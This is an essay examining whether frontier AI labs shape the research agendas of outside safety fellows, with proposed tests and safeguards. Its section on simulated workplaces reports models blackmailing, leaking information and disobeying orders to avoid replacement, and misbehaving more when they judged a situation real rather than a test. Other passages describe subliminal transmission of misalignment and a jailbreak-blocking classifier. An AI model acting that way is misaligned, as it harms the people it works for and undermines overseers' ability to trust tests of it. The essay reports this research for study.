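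Employees can also tell outsiders which methods a company could adopt. A company is unlikely to deploy a monitoring system that doubles the cost of every answer or blocks many harmless questions, however well it performs in a paper.

These points make a strong case that independence is of little use without knowledge of the labs. An auditor with no ties to a company won't catch much without knowing how it keeps its books. If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, a field that avoids the labs and works on the wrong problems could be worse than one that is too close to the labs.

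Unpublished failures leave no public record, so it is hard to check how often mentors tell outside researchers about them. Confidentiality also limits what employees can share. A mentor might know why a chatbot avoids criticising its maker but not be free to tell a postdoc studying that behaviour.

Finished projects offer better evidence, although Anthropic's accounts of the four projects below don't record whether a mentor or a fellow proposed them.

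### Subliminal learning

Anthropic's fellows studied whether a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. In Anthropic's example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers that never mention them, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version with cats, in which the student might name its favourite animal by saying "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

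The same process can transmit misalignment even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student share a base model. A developer that trains a new model on text from another model with the same base could therefore pass on a fault that nobody would find by reading the text. Lab staff know how often their company trains models this way, which may help them see why the question matters.

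The experiments didn't require inside access. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's commercial service, and the effect appeared reliably in those models and in an open-weight model. An outside team with the same idea and enough money could have found it.

Other researchers have since questioned and extended the result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If LoRA is the cause, developers who train their models in other ways have less to worry about.

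Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They generated random numbers, estimated which ones would push a model towards or away from a chosen animal, and excluded some of them from training. This was enough to change the animal the model named as its favourite. The work came out of SPAR, another mentoring programme, and its results are preliminary.

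### Tools for tracing circuits

The circuit-tracing project has the clearest origin, because it made its mentors' method available to everyone. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised two fellows, Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski. Ameisen and colleagues had described the method in 2025, but no public software could run it when the fellows began.

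It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take the input to one part of a model and predict that part's output. The concepts they extract are called features. The software then holds the model's attention patterns and a few other components fixed, so that the input to any feature *j* becomes a simple sum:

*a*ⱼ = *c* + *w*₁ⱼ*z*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*z*₂ + …

Here *c* is a constant and each *z* is the strength of an earlier feature, a word in the prompt, or an error the transcoders made. Each term is the direct effect of one of these on feature *j*. The software draws these effects as a graph from the prompt to the model's answer and removes the weak links. A user can then change a feature's strength to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

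*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small Google model continuing "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys". One feature in the graph seems to respond to the ends of plural subjects. The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. Its graphs often miss features that affect the model's attention and can leave out important steps when the transcoders make large errors.

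Outsiders can use the circuit tracing tools without writing code, through the website Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the Neuronpedia interface to Decode Research, which a MATS fellow had co-founded. Others have since built on the library. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls it the open-source reference implementation, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses it to compute graphs.

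But Anthropic had published the method, so other people could program it, and EleutherAI, a research group outside the frontier labs, wrote its own version at about the same time. Weekly access to the method's inventors probably saved the fellows time and helped them avoid mistakes. It also meant that two capable newcomers spent their fellowship making an Anthropic method easier to use, and researchers with a free tool tend to ask questions they can answer with it.

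### Sixteen models in simulated workplaces

In the blackmail study that Anthropic uses to advertise its fellowship, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models harmless business goals and access to email and sensitive information. Models from every developer, including Anthropic, misbehaved in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. Some leaked information to competitors, and models often disobeyed direct orders to avoid such behaviour. The team had not seen this behaviour in real use, and because the scenarios left the models so few alternatives, they are weak evidence of how common it would be.

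This result counts against a simple view of capture, in which mentors steer fellows away from anything that might hurt their employer. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, runs a team at Anthropic. The study also embarrassed Anthropic's competitors, but one experiment concerned Claude in particular. The researchers told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting, and it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. The finding is awkward for Anthropic because it suggests that safety tests could make Claude look better behaved than it is.

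MATS lists three of the study's authors as its own fellows, and Anthropic presents the study as work from its fellows programme. Adding up the two programmes' achievements would therefore count some papers twice.

### A defence that Anthropic adopted

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Developers have tried for years, without success, to make models that resist every jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly instead.

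Their best method starts with one successful example of each type of attack. A language model writes about 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then train a classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts, and it checks each request before the main model sees it. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same type, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen. An attack that had worked 48 per cent of the time would then work about 0.2 per cent of the time, or about 3 per cent if the attacker altered it.

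Peng and colleagues designed the defence with a company's needs in mind. Checking requests adds little delay, and they set the classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be hard if the jailbreak is subtle.

Six months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the research as an important reason the company thought it could fix jailbreaks quickly, as its safety policy required. The company aimed to fix them within days to weeks. The report describes the same procedure of generating imitations of a discovered jailbreak and training a new classifier on them.

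Anthropic now calls the work a "key component" of those safeguards. Its wording in 2025 was somewhat weaker, and it described a different set of classifiers as central. The measured reductions come from tests on GPT-4o and two open-weight models, not from Claude in everyday use.

Anthropic credits the method to "an Anthropic fellow", but the work began at MATS, and the paper appeared a month before the company launched its fellows programme. MATS, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic all funded the first author, Alwin Peng, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood gave feedback on the project's direction. Outsiders could probably have done this research without Anthropic, but they would have found it harder to get the result into Claude than Peng, who was already working at the company when the paper came out.

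### Publications and careers

More than 80 per cent of the first cohort of Anthropic's fellows produced research papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. By late 2026, Anthropic was reporting that over 65 per cent of all its fellows had published work.

The lower figure may reflect timing rather than worse results among later fellows. If 80 per cent of fellows still publish eventually, the overall rate would be 65 per cent when about one in five had finished too recently to publish. "Produced papers" and "published work" may also mean different things. Both rates are high partly because Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Mentors therefore have good reason to propose projects that can produce a paper within months.

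MATS, a program not run by any lab, has similar results. In its 2024 survey, 68 per cent of the alumni who replied had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Three-quarters of the fellows in that year's spring extension published their results in some form.

MATS also lists Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, says the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The familiar figures, that 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety and 10 per cent have founded something, cover only those who graduated before 2025. Early results can look worse. Five months after the 2024 extension, three of the 18 fellows who answered a survey were unemployed, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab's safety team and had done so.

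Alumni give MATS a lot of credit. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though "possibly" could mean a slight doubt. Only 8 per cent said MATS had made a publication much better. One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and were not sure the change was good.

People who are doing well may be more likely to answer such surveys. In 2024, 46 per cent of alumni replied. If none of the others had published, the share of all alumni who had published would be 31 per cent (0.46 × 0.68). If all of the others had, it would be 85 per cent. MATS says its 2025 survey, with 123 respondents, also leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Some of the results are hard to believe, including a table in which every respondent from one cohort works at a frontier lab.

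Even a survey that everyone answered would not show what the fellowships achieved, because MATS is so selective that many of its fellows might well have published anyway. It would be more useful to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 68 per cent of fellows published and 50 per cent of those applicants did, the programme's effect could be estimated at about 18 percentage points. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks the papers of several cohorts, but only for people MATS admitted.

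### Which gains need a lab employee

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would measure the value of the whole fellowship, and most of that value may have nothing to do with labs. In the 2024 survey, 82 per cent of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. In 2025, respondents most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), CVs (30) and professional connections (24), followed by providing a mentor's reference (21).

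A good mentor anywhere can teach experimental skills and write a reference, though a lab's name may help more on a CV. A MATS survey found that the most valued mentors were experienced and had time for their fellows. Several worked at labs, but the survey doesn't compare lab mentors with others. During the 2024 extension, when mentors stepped back, fellows got more help from MATS's research managers, who discussed technical ideas with them and kept projects on schedule.

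Mentors outside the labs have also supervised or produced important research, such as Redwood's work on AI control. They would find it harder than lab staff to share knowledge of current training runs and unpublished failures, or to get research into a company's product quickly. Former employees have some of this knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly. Evaluators with private access see some of it too, within the limits of their agreements.

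Judgement is harder to count as a gain. One MATS alumnus said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship. A fellow who absorbs a lab researcher's view of the field in three months gains the benefit of years of experience, including a sense of which problems aren't worth working on. Surveys of satisfied alumni can't show whether that sense is right, because people who have adopted a mentor's view of what matters will also use it to judge how much they learned.

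## Tests of agenda capture

Fellows often can't tell whether a lab mentor's judgement is sound or just reflects the company's outlook, so their own accounts can't show whether capture has happened. People who believe it has happened cite the field's history, or where its members work and who pays them.

### Ngo's history of alignment at the labs

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to speed up AI in the name of safety. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both, so some of this history is his own. His argument goes roughly like this:

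1. Many alignment researchers choose projects by their expected effect on how AI turns out, not by how much anyone would learn from them.
2. That effect depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check. Researchers drawn to a prestigious, well-paid project can nearly always find an argument that it helps.
3. Other people in the field seldom challenged such arguments, because they feared criticising powerful people and made a habit of assuming good faith.
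4. Work that a company would have wanted anyway therefore came to count as alignment research.

Ngo concludes that nobody should defer to the field's consensus about which research helps. If he is right, an independent researcher who follows that consensus may be serving the labs' interests without ever dealing with a lab.

Ngo's main evidence that product work came to count as alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, justified this work as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to judge unaided. It also made chatbots much more pleasant to use. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger, and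 OpenAI built ChatGPT partly from the ideas and code of these projects. The comparison probably overstated the small model's advantage, because that model had learned from ratings by the same people, and Ngo accepts that the real effect could be much smaller.

A commenter on the essay who worked on the paper *Safetywashing* reported that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated strongly with models' general ability. A company that only built stronger models would therefore seem to be making progress on safety by those benchmarks.

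Two first-hand accounts also give some evidence of timidity. Ngo discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post on criticism of AI companies because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. Another commenter, who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy department from 2018, recalled that staff guided researchers to dismiss talk of existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and to say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Relaxing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. Both accounts concern people at labs, but outsiders who relied on those people's public statements would have got a misleading picture.

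The essay explains what alignment researchers did much better than why they did it. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse, but he isn't persuaded that they did. He argued that almost any progress on alignment makes models easier to sell, so a commercial benefit is weak evidence against a project. He also thinks that today's models could have been far more dangerous, and that starting with RLHF was ordinary good science, since nobody can judge a complicated method without a simple one to compare it with.

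Ngo answered that he couldn't show the costs had outweighed the benefits, because this would require the counterfactuals he distrusts. He bases his case on how much people rationalised. But he also wants the field to treat arguments from such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, and this makes his theory very hard to test. One commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton had both left OpenAI for a small theoretical nonprofit, which is surprising if prestige was driving them. Ngo replied that the returns to working at a lab diminish after a few years, so their leaving isn't very inconsistent with his account, but if the account fits both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

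Ngo calls it "pessimization" when a group brings about the opposite of what it set out to do. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, which answers an earlier version of the idea, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, gave an explanation that requires neither self-deception nor mistakes. In early 2023 his group had several ideas for getting more out of language models, such as giving them space to think, and decided not to write them up because they would speed up AI. Researchers get no credit for papers they don't write, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has grown since 2026 began. Kulveit thinks the group would have become richer and better known if it had published. If he is right, the field could drift towards what labs want simply because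 groups that withhold such work stay small.

### Where the field's talent works

According to a claim that circulates on AI safety forums, more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs. The person who made the claim infers that the labs' incentives strongly influence the field's views on how hard alignment is and whether companies are on track to build superintelligent systems safely.

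The labs employ about 370 of the roughly 900 full-time specialists. They would have half the talent if the average lab researcher were just over 1.4 times as talented as the average outsider. That is plausible given what labs can pay, but nobody has measured it, and using pay to measure talent would assume that better-paid researchers are more talented.

It is harder to show that where people work changes what they believe. A lab benefits if its staff think alignment is manageable, but people who already think so are also more willing to join a lab, while some of those who expect disaster refuse to. Optimists would therefore be overrepresented at labs even if nobody changed their mind after joining. To separate the effect of the job from the effect of who takes it, someone would have to ask the same researchers about their views before and after they joined.

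Then the optimism has to spread to outsiders, which could happen through imitation, but newcomers imitate nonprofits as well as labs. A commenter on Ngo's essay thinks that many junior researchers took up AI control without understanding why Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had chosen it, and so "kinda wasted their time". The commenter blamed this on the field having no leader and people copying whoever has the highest status. That isn't always lab staff. One participant complained that the community respects people from labs much more than independent theorists, but another, who organises private retreats, said that people in his circles think much less of someone for having worked at a lab.

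Labs may simply be working on the right problems, in which case well-informed outsiders should come to agree with them. The talent figure fits this explanation and capture equally well.

Marks says he publishes less of his work than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is dull or specific to Anthropic's systems, but some would make other companies' models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. If labs employ much of the field's talent, such decisions affect what everyone else can build on. Marks also advises people considering a job at a lab to talk it over with someone who doesn't work at one, because lab staff might give them a selective account.

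### The capacity to report unwelcome findings

A third argument is that capture begins with financial dependence, whatever anyone's beliefs or motives, and even if nobody suppresses a finding. An organisation that checks AI companies is only useful if it could report that a company should stop. If most of its money comes from that company's staff, it might not survive making such a report. It is therefore less able to deliver bad news, even while the company behaves well and everyone involved is honest.

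This is the most convincing of the arguments, partly because it doesn't require knowing what anyone is thinking. It also most closely resembles how drug sponsorship can go wrong, since a research institute that depends on a manufacturer has a problem even if the drugs work.

Relying on donations from Anthropic employees can influence an evaluator even if those donors would tolerate bad news about the company. Employees who care about safety might go on supporting an evaluator that embarrassed Anthropic, but the evaluator can't know this beforehand, and a pessimistic guess is enough to change its plans. Most of the staff money hasn't arrived yet, so nobody has seen how donors respond to bad news, though one proponent of the capture argument has published predictions about which groups the money will favour.

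Outsiders do publish damaging results. METR wrote that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, and an outside team discovered emergent misalignment in an OpenAI product. These examples show that outsiders can still report bad news, but not that they are as able to do so as before, because we can't count the studies people decided against. METR's admission that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies is better evidence on that point. METR had its access to the companies to protect, so an argument about money alone is too narrow.

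### Topics that capture should leave neglected

If independent researchers avoid questions that could hurt the labs, some topics should have fewer researchers than they deserve. It is hard to judge how many a topic deserves, because there is no comparable field without labs. The best anyone can do is look for topics that seem understaffed and ask whether something other than avoidance explains it.

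**Theory unconnected to current models** seems to have very few researchers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 10 full-time researchers on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and marks that work as closed in 2024. By comparison, Arb Research guessed that more than 500 people worked on the routine adjustment of models' outputs.

MIRI is unlikely to have been captured by the labs. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is one of their harshest critics, and it now does little alignment research itself and mostly tries to gain time for it. Theory also lost some of its appeal when companies built capable models without first developing a theory of intelligence. The fellowships still include some theoretical work. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, supervises several MATS fellows.

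The forum post *PSA* argued more broadly that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. One researcher replied that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work if incremental methods count. How neglected this work is therefore depends heavily on whether methods for today's models will still work on much stronger ones, and the two sides disagree about that.

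**Work on slowing AI down** has hardly been measured. Arb Research includes restraint on AI capabilities in its definition of safety, but it left most such work out of its 2025 review, along with policy and strategy, so the review can't show whether this work is neglected. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. ControlAI reached politicians through cold emails, which require no goodwill from a lab. Nobody seems to have measured whether research fellows avoid related questions, such as how countries could verify a pause.

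**Criticism of the labs' safety claims** exists. Arb Research listed published critiques next to its entries on individual labs. It also noted that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda and wrote that the Chinese companies "don't attempt to be safe". Coefficient Giving, which has ties to Anthropic, funded Arb, but Arb still listed critiques of labs. However, Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and it admits that it mostly captures work on problems that researchers can already write a paper about. An investigation that needed company records and never got them would not appear.

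The shortage of theory is the clearest of these gaps, but it protects labs the least, since a theorem about ideal agents rarely embarrasses anyone. Criticism would hurt labs more, and there is a fair amount of it. This pattern doesn't fit strong capture very well. A weaker form is still possible, in which outsiders criticise models freely but investigate companies less than they otherwise would. Neither the 2025 review nor the staff counts could detect this. A count of 2026 projects by topic could, but nobody seems to have published one.

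### Why a correlation proves little

Comparing the topics of fellows who had lab mentors with those of fellows who didn't would provide very little evidence about influence, because people look for mentors who share their interests.

In a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows, half arrive wanting to study topics that labs favour. Of those 50, 40 choose lab mentors, as do 10 of the other 50. Everyone then works on what they had planned. Lab-favoured topics make up 80 per cent of the projects under lab mentors and 20 per cent under other mentors, a 60-point gap even though the mentors did not influence anyone's choice of topic.

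The absence of a gap would prove little too, since mentors outside the labs may have followed the labs' lead.

Most studies of industry's influence on AI research face this difficulty. Several count ties between companies and academics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked at computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found that technology companies had directly funded 77 of the 149 whose funding sources it could identify. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) reports Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had an author with financial ties to a technology company. These figures show how many academics might be open to influence, but not whether any changed topic.

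Other studies compare research topics directly. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing and perhaps begun to shrink, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities, with less on health, ethics and law. The most relevant comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for which Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 383 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and 795 from six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They sorted the papers with the help of an OpenAI model. By the end of that period, the companies had left research on ethics and bias to the universities.

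Commercial incentives seem to explain only part of the pattern that Strauss and colleagues attribute to them. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, but the figure was just 6 per cent at the universities, which have no commercial chatbots to protect. Academics may lack the data for such research, as the study argues, or they may be following the companies' lead, or they may find other subjects more interesting.

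Research on social media offers the nearest parallel to a study of awkward questions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had warned that a company can draw attention to its users' behaviour and away from the design of its product. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 295 articles from leading journals. They found that 49 per cent had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They then grouped the articles into five topics by shared references. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics. The other three topics, including mental health, showed no clear difference.

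One would expect this pattern if companies steered research away from their products, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove they did. The companies may instead have funded scientists who already preferred to study users. The data are also incomplete. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, it found that public records had shown only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Some articles classed as independent must therefore have had undetected company ties, which would tend to make real differences between the groups look smaller.

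A similar study of alignment would face ties that are even harder to see, since researchers don't declare friendships or hoped-for jobs in their papers. Citations might offer another clue. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that industry-funded papers were more insular in what they cited than other papers, though it only raised the question of control over topics.

### A test using mentors who change employer

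A better test would compare the fellows' projects that mentors supervised before and after moving from a nonprofit to a lab. Fabien Roger, who went from Redwood to Anthropic, would qualify if he had supervised fellows at both. A difference-in-differences design would also include mentors who stayed at nonprofits, to show how topics were changing anyway.

In the following invented example, the figures are the share of fellows' projects on topics that labs favour.

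| Mentors | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a lab | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Stayed at a nonprofit | 30% | 42% | +12 points |

The estimated effect of the move is the difference between the two changes:

(50 − 30) − (42 − 30) = 8 percentage points.

Looking only at the mentors who moved would suggest an effect of 20 points, but 12 of those probably reflect a trend that affected everybody, which leaves an estimate of 8 points. If the mentors who moved had started at 35 per cent, the estimate would fall to 3 points.

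The estimate's main assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no mentor had joined a lab. This fails if mentors join labs because their interests were already shifting toward the labs' work. Data from several cohorts before the move would help reveal such a shift, since the two groups should have followed similar trends until then. A mentor hoping for a lab job might also start proposing suitable projects a year early, which would raise the "before" figure and hide part of the effect.

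The test also assumes that labs don't influence the mentors who stay, but they almost certainly do, through papers, friends and published lists of problems. If the labs caused half of the 12-point rise at the nonprofits, their total effect on the mentors who moved would be 14 points, not 8. The design measures only what changes when a mentor gets a new employer, so it misses any influence that affects the whole field.

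A mentor who joins Anthropic will also attract applicants who want to work there, so their projects could change even if the mentor's advice didn't. Recording the topics that applicants propose before they meet a mentor would help to separate the effect of who applies from the effect of the mentor's advice. Someone who doesn't know where each mentor works should then classify the projects, using a list of lab-favoured topics fixed in advance.

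The bigger practical problem is the number of fellows. With *n* fellows in each of the four groups, and treating every project as independent, the standard error of the estimate is

√((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58)/*n*).

With 40 fellows per group, the standard error is about 15 points, so an estimate of 8 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from −22 to +38, too wide to be useful. For that interval to just exclude zero, the study would need about 550 fellows in each group, or 2,200 altogether, but MATS has had only 631 alumni in its whole history. The actual uncertainty would be greater still, because fellows with the same mentor choose from the same few projects, so their choices aren't independent. With only a handful of mentors, the study could detect only a very large effect.

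A reliable estimate of 8 points wouldn't establish capture either. The mentor may have learned at the lab that those topics matter, which would be knowledge transfer. Counting projects that could embarrass a company would be more revealing. If a mentor's fellows stopped examining Anthropic's failings after the mentor joined Anthropic, but went on examining OpenAI's, better knowledge of which problems matter would be a poor explanation, though confidentiality rules might still explain the change.

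No published study appears to have run such a test on topic choice in AI research. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) pointed out that earlier comparisons of academic and company research ignored researchers' moves between the two. It found that researchers in industry received twice as many citations on average as those in universities, and that companies tended to hire people whose work was already influential.

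Jurowetzki and colleagues came closer to testing agenda capture in 2025. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), they used 1.7 million papers by 143,000 AI researchers, published between 2000 and 2021, to study what happened when academics moved to companies. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, less novel and less disruptive their work became. A simple comparison had suggested that industry was good for a researcher's influence, but following careers over time suggested the opposite. The same reversal could occur with topics, but the study didn't measure what the papers were about. It also followed researchers who had joined companies, not outsiders who had learned from them.

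## Safeguards for independent choice of topics

Fellowships, nonprofits and funders can guard against agenda capture without waiting for proof of it. But most safeguards act on only one or two of the channels through which lab staff influence outsiders. Suppose again that an awkward question is 80 per cent as likely as a neutral one to get past each of five points between idea and paper. Removing the disadvantage at one point raises its overall chance of becoming a paper from 33 to 41 per cent of the neutral question's, and removing it at three points raises it to 64 per cent.

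### Refusing money from labs and their staff

METR's rule on donations has become stricter. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from lab employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

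Other groups had looser rules in March, or had published none. Transformer reported that Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepted money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab staff, so readers can't tell whether they turn such gifts down.

Even METR's rule has gaps, since it covers employees but not investors. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports METR. METR also gets money from pooled funds, and an Anthropic engineer could give to one of them without directing the money to METR. Closing both gaps would mean turning away a good part of the field's small group of donors.

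Refusing money is hardest for an organisation that competes with labs for staff. Barnes wrote that METR needs people who might otherwise work at a lab, and that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree as AI companies' pay soared. METR is well known and has found other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. A new nonprofit with three employees would probably find it harder to attract other donors.

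The best evidence for refusing money comes from medicine, where Oostrom found that a drug looked more effective when its maker paid for the trial. That is closer to a lab paying for an evaluation of its own model than to a lab engineer's donation. Nobody has compared the topics of alignment groups that take lab money with those of groups that don't. METR still avoided comparisons between companies even though it refused their money, and its donation rule doesn't cover the free model access that companies give it.

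### Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing its risk reports. The people who carry out the review, and anyone above them in their organisation, also may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate who works there.

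These conditions don't mention donations from Anthropic's staff. A nonprofit that held donated Anthropic shares would presumably have a financial interest until it sold them, but one that got half its budget in cash from Anthropic engineers might not. The policy also calls for reviewers with good reason to be candid, and rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, though few nonprofits depend entirely on anyone. In October Anthropic described a broader standard, under which evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

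The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, can request other reviews. Anthropic gave it that power in April, along with the power to approve reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The company still proposes the reviewers, so the trust can reject one who is friendly to the company but can't appoint a more critical one itself.

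Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, however it handles money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's condition covers current partners and housemates but doesn't mention former ones, or friends. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, which no rule about donations or relationships would change.

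### Disclosure

In a conflict-of-interest statement, researchers disclose ties that might have affected a paper, usually grants, consulting fees and shares. In the United States, drug and device makers must also report most of their payments to doctors, and the government has published the reports in a searchable database, Open Payments, since 2014. Because the companies file the reports, the database doesn't depend on doctors to remember or admit what they received.

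Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the payment, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about the payment discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse than those of volunteers who didn't know. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because the volunteers had been warned.

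In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could turn down the conflicting payment, and more of them did so when they would have had to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems more useful when people can still avoid the conflict, which a fellow who has already spent three months with a lab mentor cannot do.

Studies of whether disclosure laws change doctors' prescribing have had mixed results. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found that early laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found that prescriptions in three classes of drugs fell after the state's 2009 law. But Massachusetts restricted gifts to doctors at the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

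Lisa Bero told a National Academies workshop that disclosure doesn't eliminate bias but makes it easier to study. Alignment research could benefit from more disclosure. For example, the test that tracks mentors who move from nonprofits to labs requires data on who employed each mentor and who proposed each project, and papers rarely give both.

A useful statement in an alignment paper would cover several ties besides money.

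| Tie | What the paper would state |
|---|---|
| Mentorship | Each mentor's employer, and who proposed the project |
| Model access | Any access or free credits that the public couldn't get, and whether the company could withdraw them |
| Hiring | Job offers from labs, and applications to them, during the project |
| Publication review | Whether a company saw the draft, and whether it asked for changes |
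| Money | Grants from labs, and donations from their staff |

METR already discloses one of these ties consistently. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and labels each "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve were partnerships. The other three concerned Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the list contains no evaluation of an American lab's model done without that lab's involvement. Readers would have had trouble noticing this from the individual reports.

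Disclosure of job applications would be hard to enforce. A fellow may not want colleagues to know that she has applied to Anthropic, especially if Anthropic then rejects her. Disclosure of friendships would be harder still, because a rule that distinguishes close friends from acquaintances would require people to reveal how much they value each other. Labs could handle some of the disclosure by publishing lists of the people they mentor, hire and give special access to, much as drug companies report their payments. Labs already hold the records, so this would take them little work, though they would need the researchers' consent.

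Bero is suspicious of long lists of non-financial interests. She has seen lists like these draw attention away from money in industry-backed policies, and she thinks it is ridiculous to equate a nutrition researcher's vegetarianism with a food company's grant. Her warning is a good reason to leave hobbies and general beliefs about AI out of the statement. It applies less well to mentorship and access, which are valuable to a researcher and can be withheld by a company or its staff.

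### Separating the funder from the selector

Disclosure leaves the same people in charge of choosing projects. A pooled fund can change that by taking a company's money and letting someone else decide how to spend it, as the Alignment Project did with OpenAI's grant in its first round.

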